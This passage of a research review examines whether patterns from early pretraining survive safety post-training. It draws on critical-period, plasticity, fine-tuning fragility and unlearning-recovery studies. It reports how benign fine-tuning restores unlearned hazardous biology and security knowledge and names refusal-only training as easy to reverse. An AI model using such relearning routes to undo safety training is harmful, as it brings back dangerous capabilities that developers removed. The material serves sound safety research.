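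### A penalty that creates a critical period

Human-like effects did appear when Constantinescu and colleagues deliberately made the models less plastic. They used elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing catastrophic forgetting. After L1 training, it stores every weight's value w* and its Fisher information F. During L2 training, the loss becomes

total loss = L2 loss + λ × ½ × sum over all weights of F × (w − w*)²

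The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss if its F is 10 but only 0.002 if its F is 0.1. L2 training can therefore change weights that matter little to L1 but has to leave the important ones nearly unchanged.

The formula approximates how L1 performance worsens as the weights move. At the best weights for L1, the slope of the L1 loss is zero, so the curvature determines how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Fisher information estimates that curvature. Elastic weight consolidation uses one number per weight, whereas a full account would also include every pair of weights, which for GPT-2 means a table of about 19 quadrillion numbers.

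The penalty pulls each weight back toward w* like a spring, harder the further the weight moves, until the pull balances the push from the L2 loss and the weight stops. This would explain why the penalty limited how well the models could learn L2, whereas a lower learning rate would only have slowed their learning. More training did little to raise that limit.

With a strong penalty, the models kept L1 at its original level but learned almost no L2. With a weak one, they learned L2 well but did not retain L1. Keeping L1 at the level of a model that never changed language raised the L2 loss by roughly 1.5. If that is the loss per token, the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 4.5. For their main results, Constantinescu and colleagues chose the λ that made the models about equally good at both languages (20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa). These models were worse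 at L2 than the ordinary sequential models but much better at L1.

Developers don't normally use such a penalty to protect pretraining knowledge during post-training. Preference training against a frozen copy of the model, as in Olmo 3, also limits change, but it constrains the model's answers rather than particular weights.

### What the language experiment rules out

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that their models refute the strong experiential claim that successful statistical learning always produces critical period effects. They consider the results consistent with an innate critical period in people, but only weak evidence for one, since other artificial learners might show the effects without a penalty. They suggest that the older networks became entrenched because they were so small, while modern ones have enough spare capacity to learn new material.

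They caution that the strong claim applies only to learners that master their first language, and the GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence 75 percent of the time, whereas people agree with the test's answers 89 percent of the time. The models also learned from text alone, without the shared surroundings that connect a person's two languages. The experiment did not simulate people who learn even their first language late, the group with the clearest age effects, because that would require experience other than language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) leaves them out for the same reason.

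The most important caveat for safety is that the learning rate, which fell during training on the first language, was raised again at the start of training on the second. This is standard practice, but it may have made the models artificially easy to change. The second language also had as much text as the first. Safety post-training is very different in both respects. In Olmo 3, post-training used far less text than pretraining, and its preference stage used a far lower learning rate.

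An old pattern could therefore survive safety post-training even if it had no special place in the network, because the later training moved the weights so little. That would support premise 3, that safety post-training is too small or too narrow, but not the part of premise 1 about order. To test that part, a researcher could place the same documents early in one pretraining run and late in another, give both models identical safety training and compare what survives. The early documents would probably need some repetition later, or ordinary forgetting would erase what the model learned from them before safety training began.

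### Traces of training order

A model can lose the ability to use material it learned early and still carry signs of when it learned that material. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a released language model with 1 billion weights on six sets of questions and answers, one after another, with five passes over each set. They replaced the names of the 16,000 famous people in the questions with meaningless strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them.

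They then asked about the strings in a new way and recorded the model's internal activity. When they averaged the activity for each set, the six averages fell along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on. Differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result.

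A set's position on the line depends more on how recently the model trained on it than on when the model first saw it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, the set's average moved to the most recent end. Extra training on a set also moved it in that direction. People the model had never seen were at the other end, so older material lay closer to unknown material. An entrenched early memory should look strong, but these traces show no sign of that strength.

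The traces were nevertheless hard to erase. The model was next trained for 30 passes on all six sets mixed together, which did not reward keeping them apart. The classifier could still separate the first set from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes a model to lose a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective. Safety post-training might leave old patterns in place for the same reason.

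After further training, the model could report with 80 percent accuracy which of two training stages a string came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use such information to identify and resist recently inserted beliefs, but they did not test this. All their experiments gave further training to models that had already finished pretraining, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a model carries similar traces of the order of its pretraining data.

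Hidden traces could matter even if the model never uses them in its answers, because they might make old material easier to learn again. In the language experiment, scores on the understanding tasks fell less than grammar scores after the switch away from English. The understanding tasks included some further training in English, so the models may have quickly relearned some of what they had lost. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found lasting traces of an abandoned language in speech models and argues that the order of experience alone can produce critical period effects. That is compatible with Constantinescu and colleagues' results if order affects what remains inside a network more than what the network can do immediately.

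### Material that never stops appearing

The evidence for premise 1 is therefore much weaker for order than for frequency. In small networks, early items can be learned better than later ones by the end of training if they stay in the training data and share little with the later items. No experiment described here shows that, with equal exposure, a language model retains an ability better because it learned it first. The small model that learned the pronoun rule early and then lost it is evidence against such an effect.

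The abandoned first language is also an imperfect model of pretraining knowledge, because its text disappeared completely at the switch. Most of what a model learns first in pretraining, such as common words, basic grammar and well-known facts, keeps appearing through the end of pretraining and in post-training. Even training on refusals in English gives the model practice in English. Such material resembles the L1 in the sequential-interleaved schedule, where continued practice was enough to preserve it. If these patterns survive safety training, repetition is enough to explain why, and they need not have become entrenched by being learned first.

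Detailed instructions for causing harm are more like the abandoned language, because safety examples rarely repeat them. The language experiment suggests that enough training on other text would remove them, at least from the model's immediate answers, no matter how early the model learned them. But post-training is short, and much of the knowledge behind those instructions is ordinary chemistry or programming, which the model still uses to answer harmless questions during post-training.

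## Whether long training makes a model less able to learn

Long pretraining could also hamper safety training by making a model less able to learn in general, known as a loss of plasticity, without entrenching any particular concept. To distinguish loss of plasticity from entrenchment, researchers could take an early and a late checkpoint of the same model and teach each one that Australia's capital is Melbourne and that an invented country has an invented capital. If the late checkpoint needs more training to learn both claims, it has lost plasticity. If it needs more only for the claim about Australia, the old fact is entrenched.

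As in the case of the invented country, most experiments on long training measure how well a model picks up material that has little to do with what it learned before.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, so the main run included no Vietnamese. They chose Vietnamese because it has little in common with the other eight languages.

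A single score at the end would miss how quickly the copy learned. They therefore measured its loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps, about 100 times in all, and took the area under the resulting curve. Divided by the number of steps, this area is the average loss over the whole run. Suppose one copy's loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 over the full run, while another's makes the same fall in the first half and then stays at 3. Both finish at 3, but the first averages 4 and the second 3.5, so the second counts as the better learner. The score for each cycle *k* is

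percentage change = 100 × (area after cycle *k* ÷ area after cycle 1 − 1)

A positive number means that the model learns Vietnamese less well than it did after one cycle.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, the smallest ones first. The models with 5 million and 12 million weights began to decline right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million improved until the seventh. Before declining, larger models also benefited more from training on the other languages, which reduced the area by over 1.5 percent in the largest model and by 0.5 percent in the one with 53 million weights.

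These effects are small. In the smallest model, the area was 1.7 percent larger after training on Russian alone than after training on English alone, so the choice of language can matter as much as many cycles of training. The area also can't show whether a model learns like adult language learners, who start fast but end at a lower level, because a model that started fast and levelled off too soon could have the same area as one that started slowly and caught up.

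### A formula for when the decline begins

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset of plasticity loss as the point where the area is smallest. They tested the models more often around that point, smoothed the results and fitted a formula to them:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens before the decline begins.

| Weights | Observed onset, in blocks | Onset from the formula |
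|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives an onset of 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights the onset is about 9 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model, which trained on roughly 6 trillion, would not have reached it. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training, so it would have passed its onset at around 4.5 trillion.

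All of these figures are extrapolations from models with less than a third of a billion weights. A curve in which the onset grows with the logarithm of model size fits the eight points somewhat less well and puts the onset for 1 billion weights at only 127 blocks, or about 0.6 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues emphasise that the exponent is below 1, so doubling the model size less than doubles the onset. But the exponent's standard error is about 0.10, and with only eight models the data can't rule out a value of 1.

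A model past the onset of decline is not necessarily a poor learner. The model with 27 million weights began to decline after 80 billion tokens, but until 320 billion tokens it still learned Vietnamese better than it had after the first cycle.

The decline also occurs without abrupt switches between languages. The three smallest models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. This result is relevant to ordinary pretraining, which also mixes documents on different subjects. Models in the critical-period experiments, which switched language only once, may have shown no harm from a late start because the decline takes longer to appear.

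Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the decline inside the networks. The average size of the weights tended to grow, but in the 106-million-weight model it shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse. Some layers filled up with dormant units, whose average activity is less than 1 percent of the layer's average. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95 percent of units were dormant. Yet the 12-million-weight model declined more severely than either of these two, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. They also looked for attention heads (the parts that select which earlier words to use) that spread their attention almost evenly or fixed it on very few words, but neither failure consistently accompanied the decline.

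### Fragile models and rigid models

Long pretraining can also make a larger model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a set of science questions. More pretraining had always improved performance before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy's overall performance fell to the level of copies trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion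 tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their formula is consistent with both results. This is only weak support for it, because many other formulas would also predict an onset beyond 3 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights. The two groups also measured different things, since a model can do badly after fine-tuning either by learning too little or by forgetting too much.

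Springer and colleagues' smaller experiments point mainly to forgetting. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code or everyday questions at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, extra pretraining improved the model by more than it increased this damage, but eventually the added damage outweighed the improvement.

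Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage with a formula:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the curvature is how sharply the pretraining loss bends upward in that direction. If the weights move a distance of 0.2 and the curvature is 5, the loss rises by 0.1. If the curvature is 25, the same move raises it by 0.5. In models with 60 million weights, Watts and colleagues found that curvature increased with the length of pretraining. The formula tends to overestimate the damage for heavily trained models, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

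Ordinary fine-tuning lacks the penalty used in elastic weight consolidation, so a weight can still move where the old loss has high curvature, but the move does more harm to old abilities. A heavily trained model may therefore be fragile (it loses old abilities easily) rather than rigid (it keeps old abilities but has trouble learning new ones).

There is some evidence that long pretraining makes a model less able to learn new tasks, but more evidence that it makes the model more likely to lose existing abilities during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on six tasks, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each new task. Models with very long pretraining eventually became worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, but worse at the new task itself in only two. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining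 kept improving its image scores, but its scores on some language tests fell further. The lower scores on following instructions are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned that skill less well from fine-tuning or may have lost general abilities that good answers also depend on.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make language models less stable under fine-tuning, whereas it made small vision models more stable.

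### How pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins

The number of tokens may not be the main cause of this fragility. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this makes models more sensitive. Large steps tend to push training out of narrow valleys in the loss, while small steps let it settle in them. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the highest curvature of the loss tends to level off near 2 divided by the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles that level.

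SmolLM3 is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues estimated the model's curvature at different points in pretraining and found that it stayed steady until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly at the same time. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

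Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models pretrained with constant and falling learning rates. The models with constant rates predicted text less well at the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning they beat the best models with falling rates by 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the advantage at 1 billion weights was 0.7 points. These differences are modest, but they show that the best model before fine-tuning may not be the best afterwards.

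The amount of training could still matter. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always ended at zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But because the rate fell gradually throughout each run, longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more training from the effect of low learning rates. A falling rate can't explain the trouble with Vietnamese, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each block.

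Developers can also reduce the curvature directly. Watts and colleagues used a method that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. They applied it for 50 billion tokens to a model with 1 billion weights, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The method reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems and by 35 percent after fine-tuning on instruction data, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on text about music.

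Changing only how fine-tuning begins can remove much of the problem. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B and then replaced the sudden switch to new data with a gradual one:

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

The value of α starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1. With this schedule, later checkpoints performed as well as earlier ones or better, and the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also helped. Long pretraining had evidently not destroyed OLMo-1B's ability to learn.

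### Weight decay

Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = weight after the gradient step − learning rate × λ × old weight

The usual value of λ is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about 90 percent of its value after 2,500 steps. If λ is 1, it keeps about 37 percent.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay (λ), then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. In the 140-token model, the usual λ of 0.1 gave a slightly lower pretraining loss than 0.3 (2.609 compared with 2.621) but worse results after fine-tuning.

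Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score on a task, so a model that starts with a better grasp of the material also counts as more plastic. Part of the benefit of stronger weight decay may be such a head start. In models trained with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal activity. These models also had a smaller gap between their losses on pretraining text and new text, which suggests that they memorized less of their specific training text. It would be worth testing whether stronger weight decay also makes common facts easier to unlearn.

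One of the twelve tasks was safety training. Han and colleagues mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general instructions, then used another model to score the harmfulness of answers to 100 malicious requests. They report that stronger weight decay helped here too, but they compared values of λ and did not isolate the effect of longer pretraining. A lower harmfulness score also can't show whether training removed the old behaviour or only suppressed it.

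### Consequences for safety training

A general loss of plasticity could support premise 3, because a less plastic model would gain less from the same safety data. However, the effects on learning Vietnamese are small, and nobody has shown that they carry over to learning to refuse. A general loss of plasticity does not support premise 2, that frequent or early concepts are especially hard to change.

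Fragility counts against a broad version of premise 2 because it means fine-tuning disturbs old abilities more easily after long pretraining. But some abilities may be more fragile than others. In the unlearning experiments, common facts often survived in more forms than rare ones, even as the model's general performance suffered. A model could get worse at predicting web text overall and still retain the facts it had seen most often. Tracking common and rare facts separately as pretraining gets longer would test this.

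Fragility could also protect old patterns indirectly, by making developers more cautious. If the curvature is five times as high, the formula implies that moving the weights less than half as far does the same damage. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still teaches the new task. In their experiments on Anthropic-HH, models trained in smaller steps kept more of their old abilities at the same fine-tuning loss, and their internal activity stayed closer to the original. Smaller steps can therefore preserve useful abilities such as arithmetic, but they might also preserve harmful patterns that larger steps would have removed.

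## Fast relearning as evidence of what was never removed

Fine-tuning in small steps could leave a model with old patterns that don't show in its answers. Researchers can look for these patterns by teaching the model the old material again and measuring how much less training it needs than it did the first time.

### Measuring savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in 1885. People who seem to have forgotten something relearn it in less time than they first needed. For a network, let N be the number of steps it takes to reach a chosen score. Then

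savings = 1 − (N for the relearner ÷ N for the comparison learner)

Ebbinghaus compared relearning with first learning, but a network may have picked up other useful skills in between. The right comparison is with a model that had the same later training but was never trained on the original material. Suppose a model needs 1,000 steps to learn to transcribe German, loses the skill during training on French, and then needs 600 steps to get it back. Compared with its own first attempt, the savings are 40 percent. But a model trained only on French might learn German in 700 steps, because the two languages share many sounds. Compared with that model, the savings are only 14 percent. The other 300 steps of the head start came from French and are no evidence that any German survived.

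### What adoptees keep of a lost language

Children adopted abroad nearly provide this comparison, because researchers can test them alongside people who grew up with the new language and never learned the old one. The old language usually disappears within months, even in some children as old as nine, according to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language*. It describes young adults in France who had left Korea between ages three and nine and could not pick out Korean among sentences in several languages.

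In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested how much Korean was retained by adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families. *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults* reports that the adoptees did no better than native French speakers who had never been exposed to Korean. One interpretation was that the first language vanishes completely, leaving the brain free to learn the second as if it were the first.

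Kenneth Hyltenstam and colleagues argued against this in 2009. *Lost but not erased* reports that, in their study, Korean adoptees in Sweden did better with Korean sounds than other Swedish speakers, but worse at judging Korean grammar. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* found that adoptees in the Netherlands also relearned Korean sounds better than Dutch speakers with no early experience of Korean learned them. Their pronunciation was also better, as rated by Korean listeners who heard the recordings in random order and did not know which speakers were adoptees, Dutch or Korean. The adoptees still scored well below native speakers.

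Brain recordings can reveal a trace of early learning without any relearning. The Independent's *Unconscious languages* describes a 2014 experiment in which Canadian girls aged 9 to 17 listened to Mandarin during brain scans. Some had come from China as infants and now spoke only French. Their brain activity was more like that of girls who still spoke Mandarin than that of girls who had only ever spoken French. McGill Reporter's *First language wires brain for later language-learning* describes a later study in which the same researchers asked children to identify invented French words such as "vapagne". Early experience of Chinese also affected how the children's brains handled these words.

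*Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) measured the brain's automatic response to an odd sound in a repetitive series. Participants watched a silent film while hearing syllables that occasionally changed in tone, which distinguishes words in Mandarin, or in a vowel, which distinguishes words in Swedish. Native Mandarin speakers responded more strongly to the tone change than to the vowel change, as did 18 adults who had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of about 18 months and had heard almost no Chinese for over 15 years. Native Swedish speakers showed no reliable difference between the two.

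Norrman and colleagues also thought the adoptees' brain rhythms suggested that the adoptees were inhibiting the old sound categories, which would make this a human case of suppression. That interpretation is less certain than the finding that the sensitivity survived. The strength of the response had no detectable relation to age at adoption (correlation −0.05), so longer exposure to Chinese did not seem to leave a stronger trace. However, with only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

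These results are compatible if adoptees retain mostly knowledge of sounds. Recognising a Korean sentence may require words or phrases that the adoptee no longer has, while a test of single sounds does not. Adoptees may retain little else partly because a child of 18 months knows many of the sounds of a language but little of its grammar.

### A speech model that relearns its first language

Adoptees' brains mature while they lose one language and learn another, so these studies can't separate the effects of experience from those of growing up. Peter Plantinga and colleagues therefore imitated adoption in speech recognition models, which do not mature. They kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up so that early learning would not persist merely because later updates were smaller.

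Each model had 109 million weights. Twelve encoder layers turned sound into internal representations, and six decoder layers turned these into text. The training data contained about 1,000 hours of recordings each in English, French and German. In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates, or about five passes through the recordings. By then it got 13.8 percent of German words wrong. Training then switched abruptly to French alone.

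After 4,000 updates on French, the model appeared to have lost its German. When Plantinga and colleagues connected its encoder to the original German decoder, the combination predicted 25.9 percent of word fragments correctly. It scored 25.4 percent with shuffled sound, so the decoder was guessing almost entirely from the preceding text. The model's French ended up as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6 percent compared with 93.7 percent). The German test shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, not that the encoder had lost German.

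The finished models were then trained on German until they predicted 70 percent of word fragments correctly. The model that had started with German needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model, and 12.8 percent fewer than a model that had started with English, a relative of German, before switching to French. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the German-first model would need 857 and the English-first model about 983, so an early start in a related language explains very little of the savings.

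This is good evidence that the model retained some German, because both comparison models had learned French but had never been trained on German. The advantage is modest, though, since a model that had once been fairly good at German still needed about 86 percent as many training steps as one that started with none.

### Why the lowest layers might keep a trace

Plantinga and colleagues looked for the surviving German in three ways. First, they trained simple classifiers to identify speech sounds from the activity in each encoder layer. The German-first model's advantage over the French-only model on German sounds was largest in layers 1 to 4, which process features simpler than whole speech sounds. It shrank in layers 5 to 8, where speech sounds are easiest to identify, and disappeared in layers 9 to 12.

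They also played 500 German recordings to each model and compared which recordings the models treated as similar. In the lowest layers, the German-first model stayed closer to a German model than a French-only model did, by 8.3 percent on their scale. The gap stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French. The English-first model was also closer than the French-only model, by 6.3 percent, and the margins of error for the two results overlap. This measure therefore cannot distinguish a memory of German from a more general benefit from learning a related language.

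The third method, layer swapping, tests whether the lowest layers cause the savings. Plantinga and colleagues exchanged a group of encoder layers between the German-first and French-only models. To make the swapped layers fit, they trained only a few connecting parts on French for 2,000 steps. Then they trained both hybrids on German. Exchanging layers 1 to 4 consistently left the smallest difference in relearning speed between the models. The abstract of *Lost but not erased* describes the advantage as disappearing, but the introduction claims only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it.

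The amount of early German also mattered, but more German did not always leave a larger trace. Measured on a slightly different scale, the trace in the lowest layers grew from about 4 percent after 3,400 updates on the first language to about 8 percent after 5,000. It peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 updates and had begun to decline by 8,400. Three of the four language pairs followed this pattern, while the trace in models that switched from English to French kept growing. These figures measure the similarity of internal activity, and the relearning experiment used only models with 8,400 updates on German, so nobody knows whether savings peak in the same way.

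A theory in which more practice always means stronger entrenchment does not predict such a peak. Plantinga and colleagues propose a different kind of entrenchment, which arises because higher layers compute words from what the lower layers supply. A large change at the bottom would disrupt everything above it, while a change near the top would disrupt little. Training on French should therefore reuse and adjust the lower layers but overwrite the higher ones. This is the dependence version of premise 1, and it also fits the experiments in which blurred images did lasting damage but upside-down images did not.

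The experiment gives clearer evidence of where the trace is than of why it stays there. The lowest layers may have kept some German because their features also worked for French, so training put no pressure on them to change. Giving the higher layers new random weights at the switch would test the dependence account. If those layers had been holding the lower ones in place, the lower ones should change more and the savings should shrink.

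The dependence account is somewhat encouraging for safety. If only the foundations are hard to change, a network should be able to replace the knowledge it builds on them. Plantinga and colleagues expect grammar, for example, to leave a weaker trace than sound, although they did not test this.

### Recovering answers that the new text does not contain

Unlearned language models often recover far more than the speech models did, and after far less training. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recover missing answers after fine-tuning on text that does not contain them. In one experiment, they trained a model on text from and about the Harry Potter novels, then made it unlearn that text. They then fine-tuned it on text that left out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to produce her name again, in more than 70 percent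 of tests at the highest, although recovery became harder the longer the unlearning had lasted.

Hu and colleagues also used a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, with another model grading the answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent reduced the average grade from 5.92 to 1.67. Fine-tuning on general text about related subjects, which contained no direct answers to the questions, then raised it to 5.2, recovering 83 percent of the loss. With NPO the grade fell to 1 and returned to 5.08, also a recovery of 83 percent. In both cases the unlearning had changed only a small set of added weights, and they found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse.

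In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that a text's sentence form matters more than its subject in bringing back missing knowledge. They point out that an earlier benchmark credited the subject but gave the most relevant texts more training steps. When they equalised the steps, meaningless filler text did about as well as text about Harry Potter in restoring answers about the novels.

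Their main experiment used a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test was whether it could again give an author's full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. A second set asked for full names, but those of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

similarity = 1 − (smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

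For example, four character changes turn "born in Rome" into "born in Oslo", and both phrases are 12 characters long, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test material, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, only the questions about names brought the missing names back.

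This happened because the answers all began with much the same phrase, "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had raised the loss on that phrase more than on the name after it. Training on the phrase with other authors made the model able to produce it again, and the model then produced the name too. Unlearning had apparently impaired the model's ability to begin the answer more than its knowledge of the name.

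Yoon and colleagues then reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them. The loss now rose about equally on the phrase and the name, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the names did not return. The model also did better with the authors it was meant to remember. As with the adults who learned to hear English "r" and "l" in new words after practising with varied speakers, varied training carried over to cases outside the training set. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because rewording the forget set also reduced its similarity to the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22, which may have made the relearning test easier to pass.

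By the same test, models trained only to refuse such questions were far more vulnerable than models that had undergone unlearning.

Strong recovery is not in itself a sign of entrenchment, because unlearning lasts a few dozen steps in some of these experiments and can leave most of the knowledge in place. By contrast, the speech model's German went through more than 15,000 updates of training on French, and only a small part of it survived.

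### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether performance on the retain set also collapsed and whether relearning restores performance on the forget set. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible and preserve performance on the retain set.

They gave Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, 100 unlearning requests in a row. Then they briefly fine-tuned it on the forget set. Before any unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set. These are the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates:

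| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | Internal shift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

The internal shift is the average distance that each layer's activity moved along the two directions in which it originally varied most. The unlearned model looked ruined at all three learning rates. The two models with small shifts recovered completely, while the one with a large shift did not. This difference would have been hard to predict from accuracy alone.

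At the highest learning rate, though, unlearning damaged the whole model so badly that it was unusable. Xu and colleagues came closer to lasting forgetting in a usable model by updating only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8 percent and rose only to 46.9 percent after relearning. Accuracy on the retain set fell by about ten points, a limited but not trivial loss. They rightly call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible, because the relearning used retained text instead of the forget set, and in their main experiments even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

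A study of image classifiers by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, also connects recovery with distance. They measured how far unlearning had moved the weights:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (new weight − old weight)²)

Methods that moved the weights further were generally better at preventing recovery. One new method added random noise to every weight, then repaired the damage by training on the retain set. Another directly rewarded moving the weights further. Both resisted relearning much better than methods that changed only the model's outputs or internal activity. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

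The curvature formula for fine-tuning would predict that drawback. But the evidence relating distance to recovery comes from small image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for safety training in large language models.

### When slow relearning is not removal

Failure to relearn can also be misleading. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Relearning a small part of the set would then switch off the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

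One unlearning method is designed to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set at random into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. If the theory is right, relearning C should switch off only the last inhibitor, and the one that suppresses A should remain.

Qian and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, where random guessing scores 0.25. The underlying unlearning method scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set.

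| Part relearned | Part tested | Score after ordinary unlearning | Score after layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| C | B | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| B | A | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| B | C | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| A | B | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| A | C | 0.45 | 0.50 |

As predicted, the layered method blocked recovery in only one direction. Relearning C restored almost nothing of A, while relearning A restored C at least as well as before. With a different unlearning method, the protection worked partly in both directions.

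The parts were random samples of the same material, so the model presumably knew A as well as it knew C before unlearning. The difference in recovery therefore comes from how the method suppressed each part, and a low score on A can't show that A was gone. When the relearning material was ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions, relearning C raised the score on A from 0.26 to 0.36. Recovery gives only a lower limit on what a model has kept, because better relearning material may always reveal more.

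### What fast relearning can prove

Fast relearning does not always show that a model kept something. Siddiqui and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, because their networks were small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Such a control is rarely available for a large language model.

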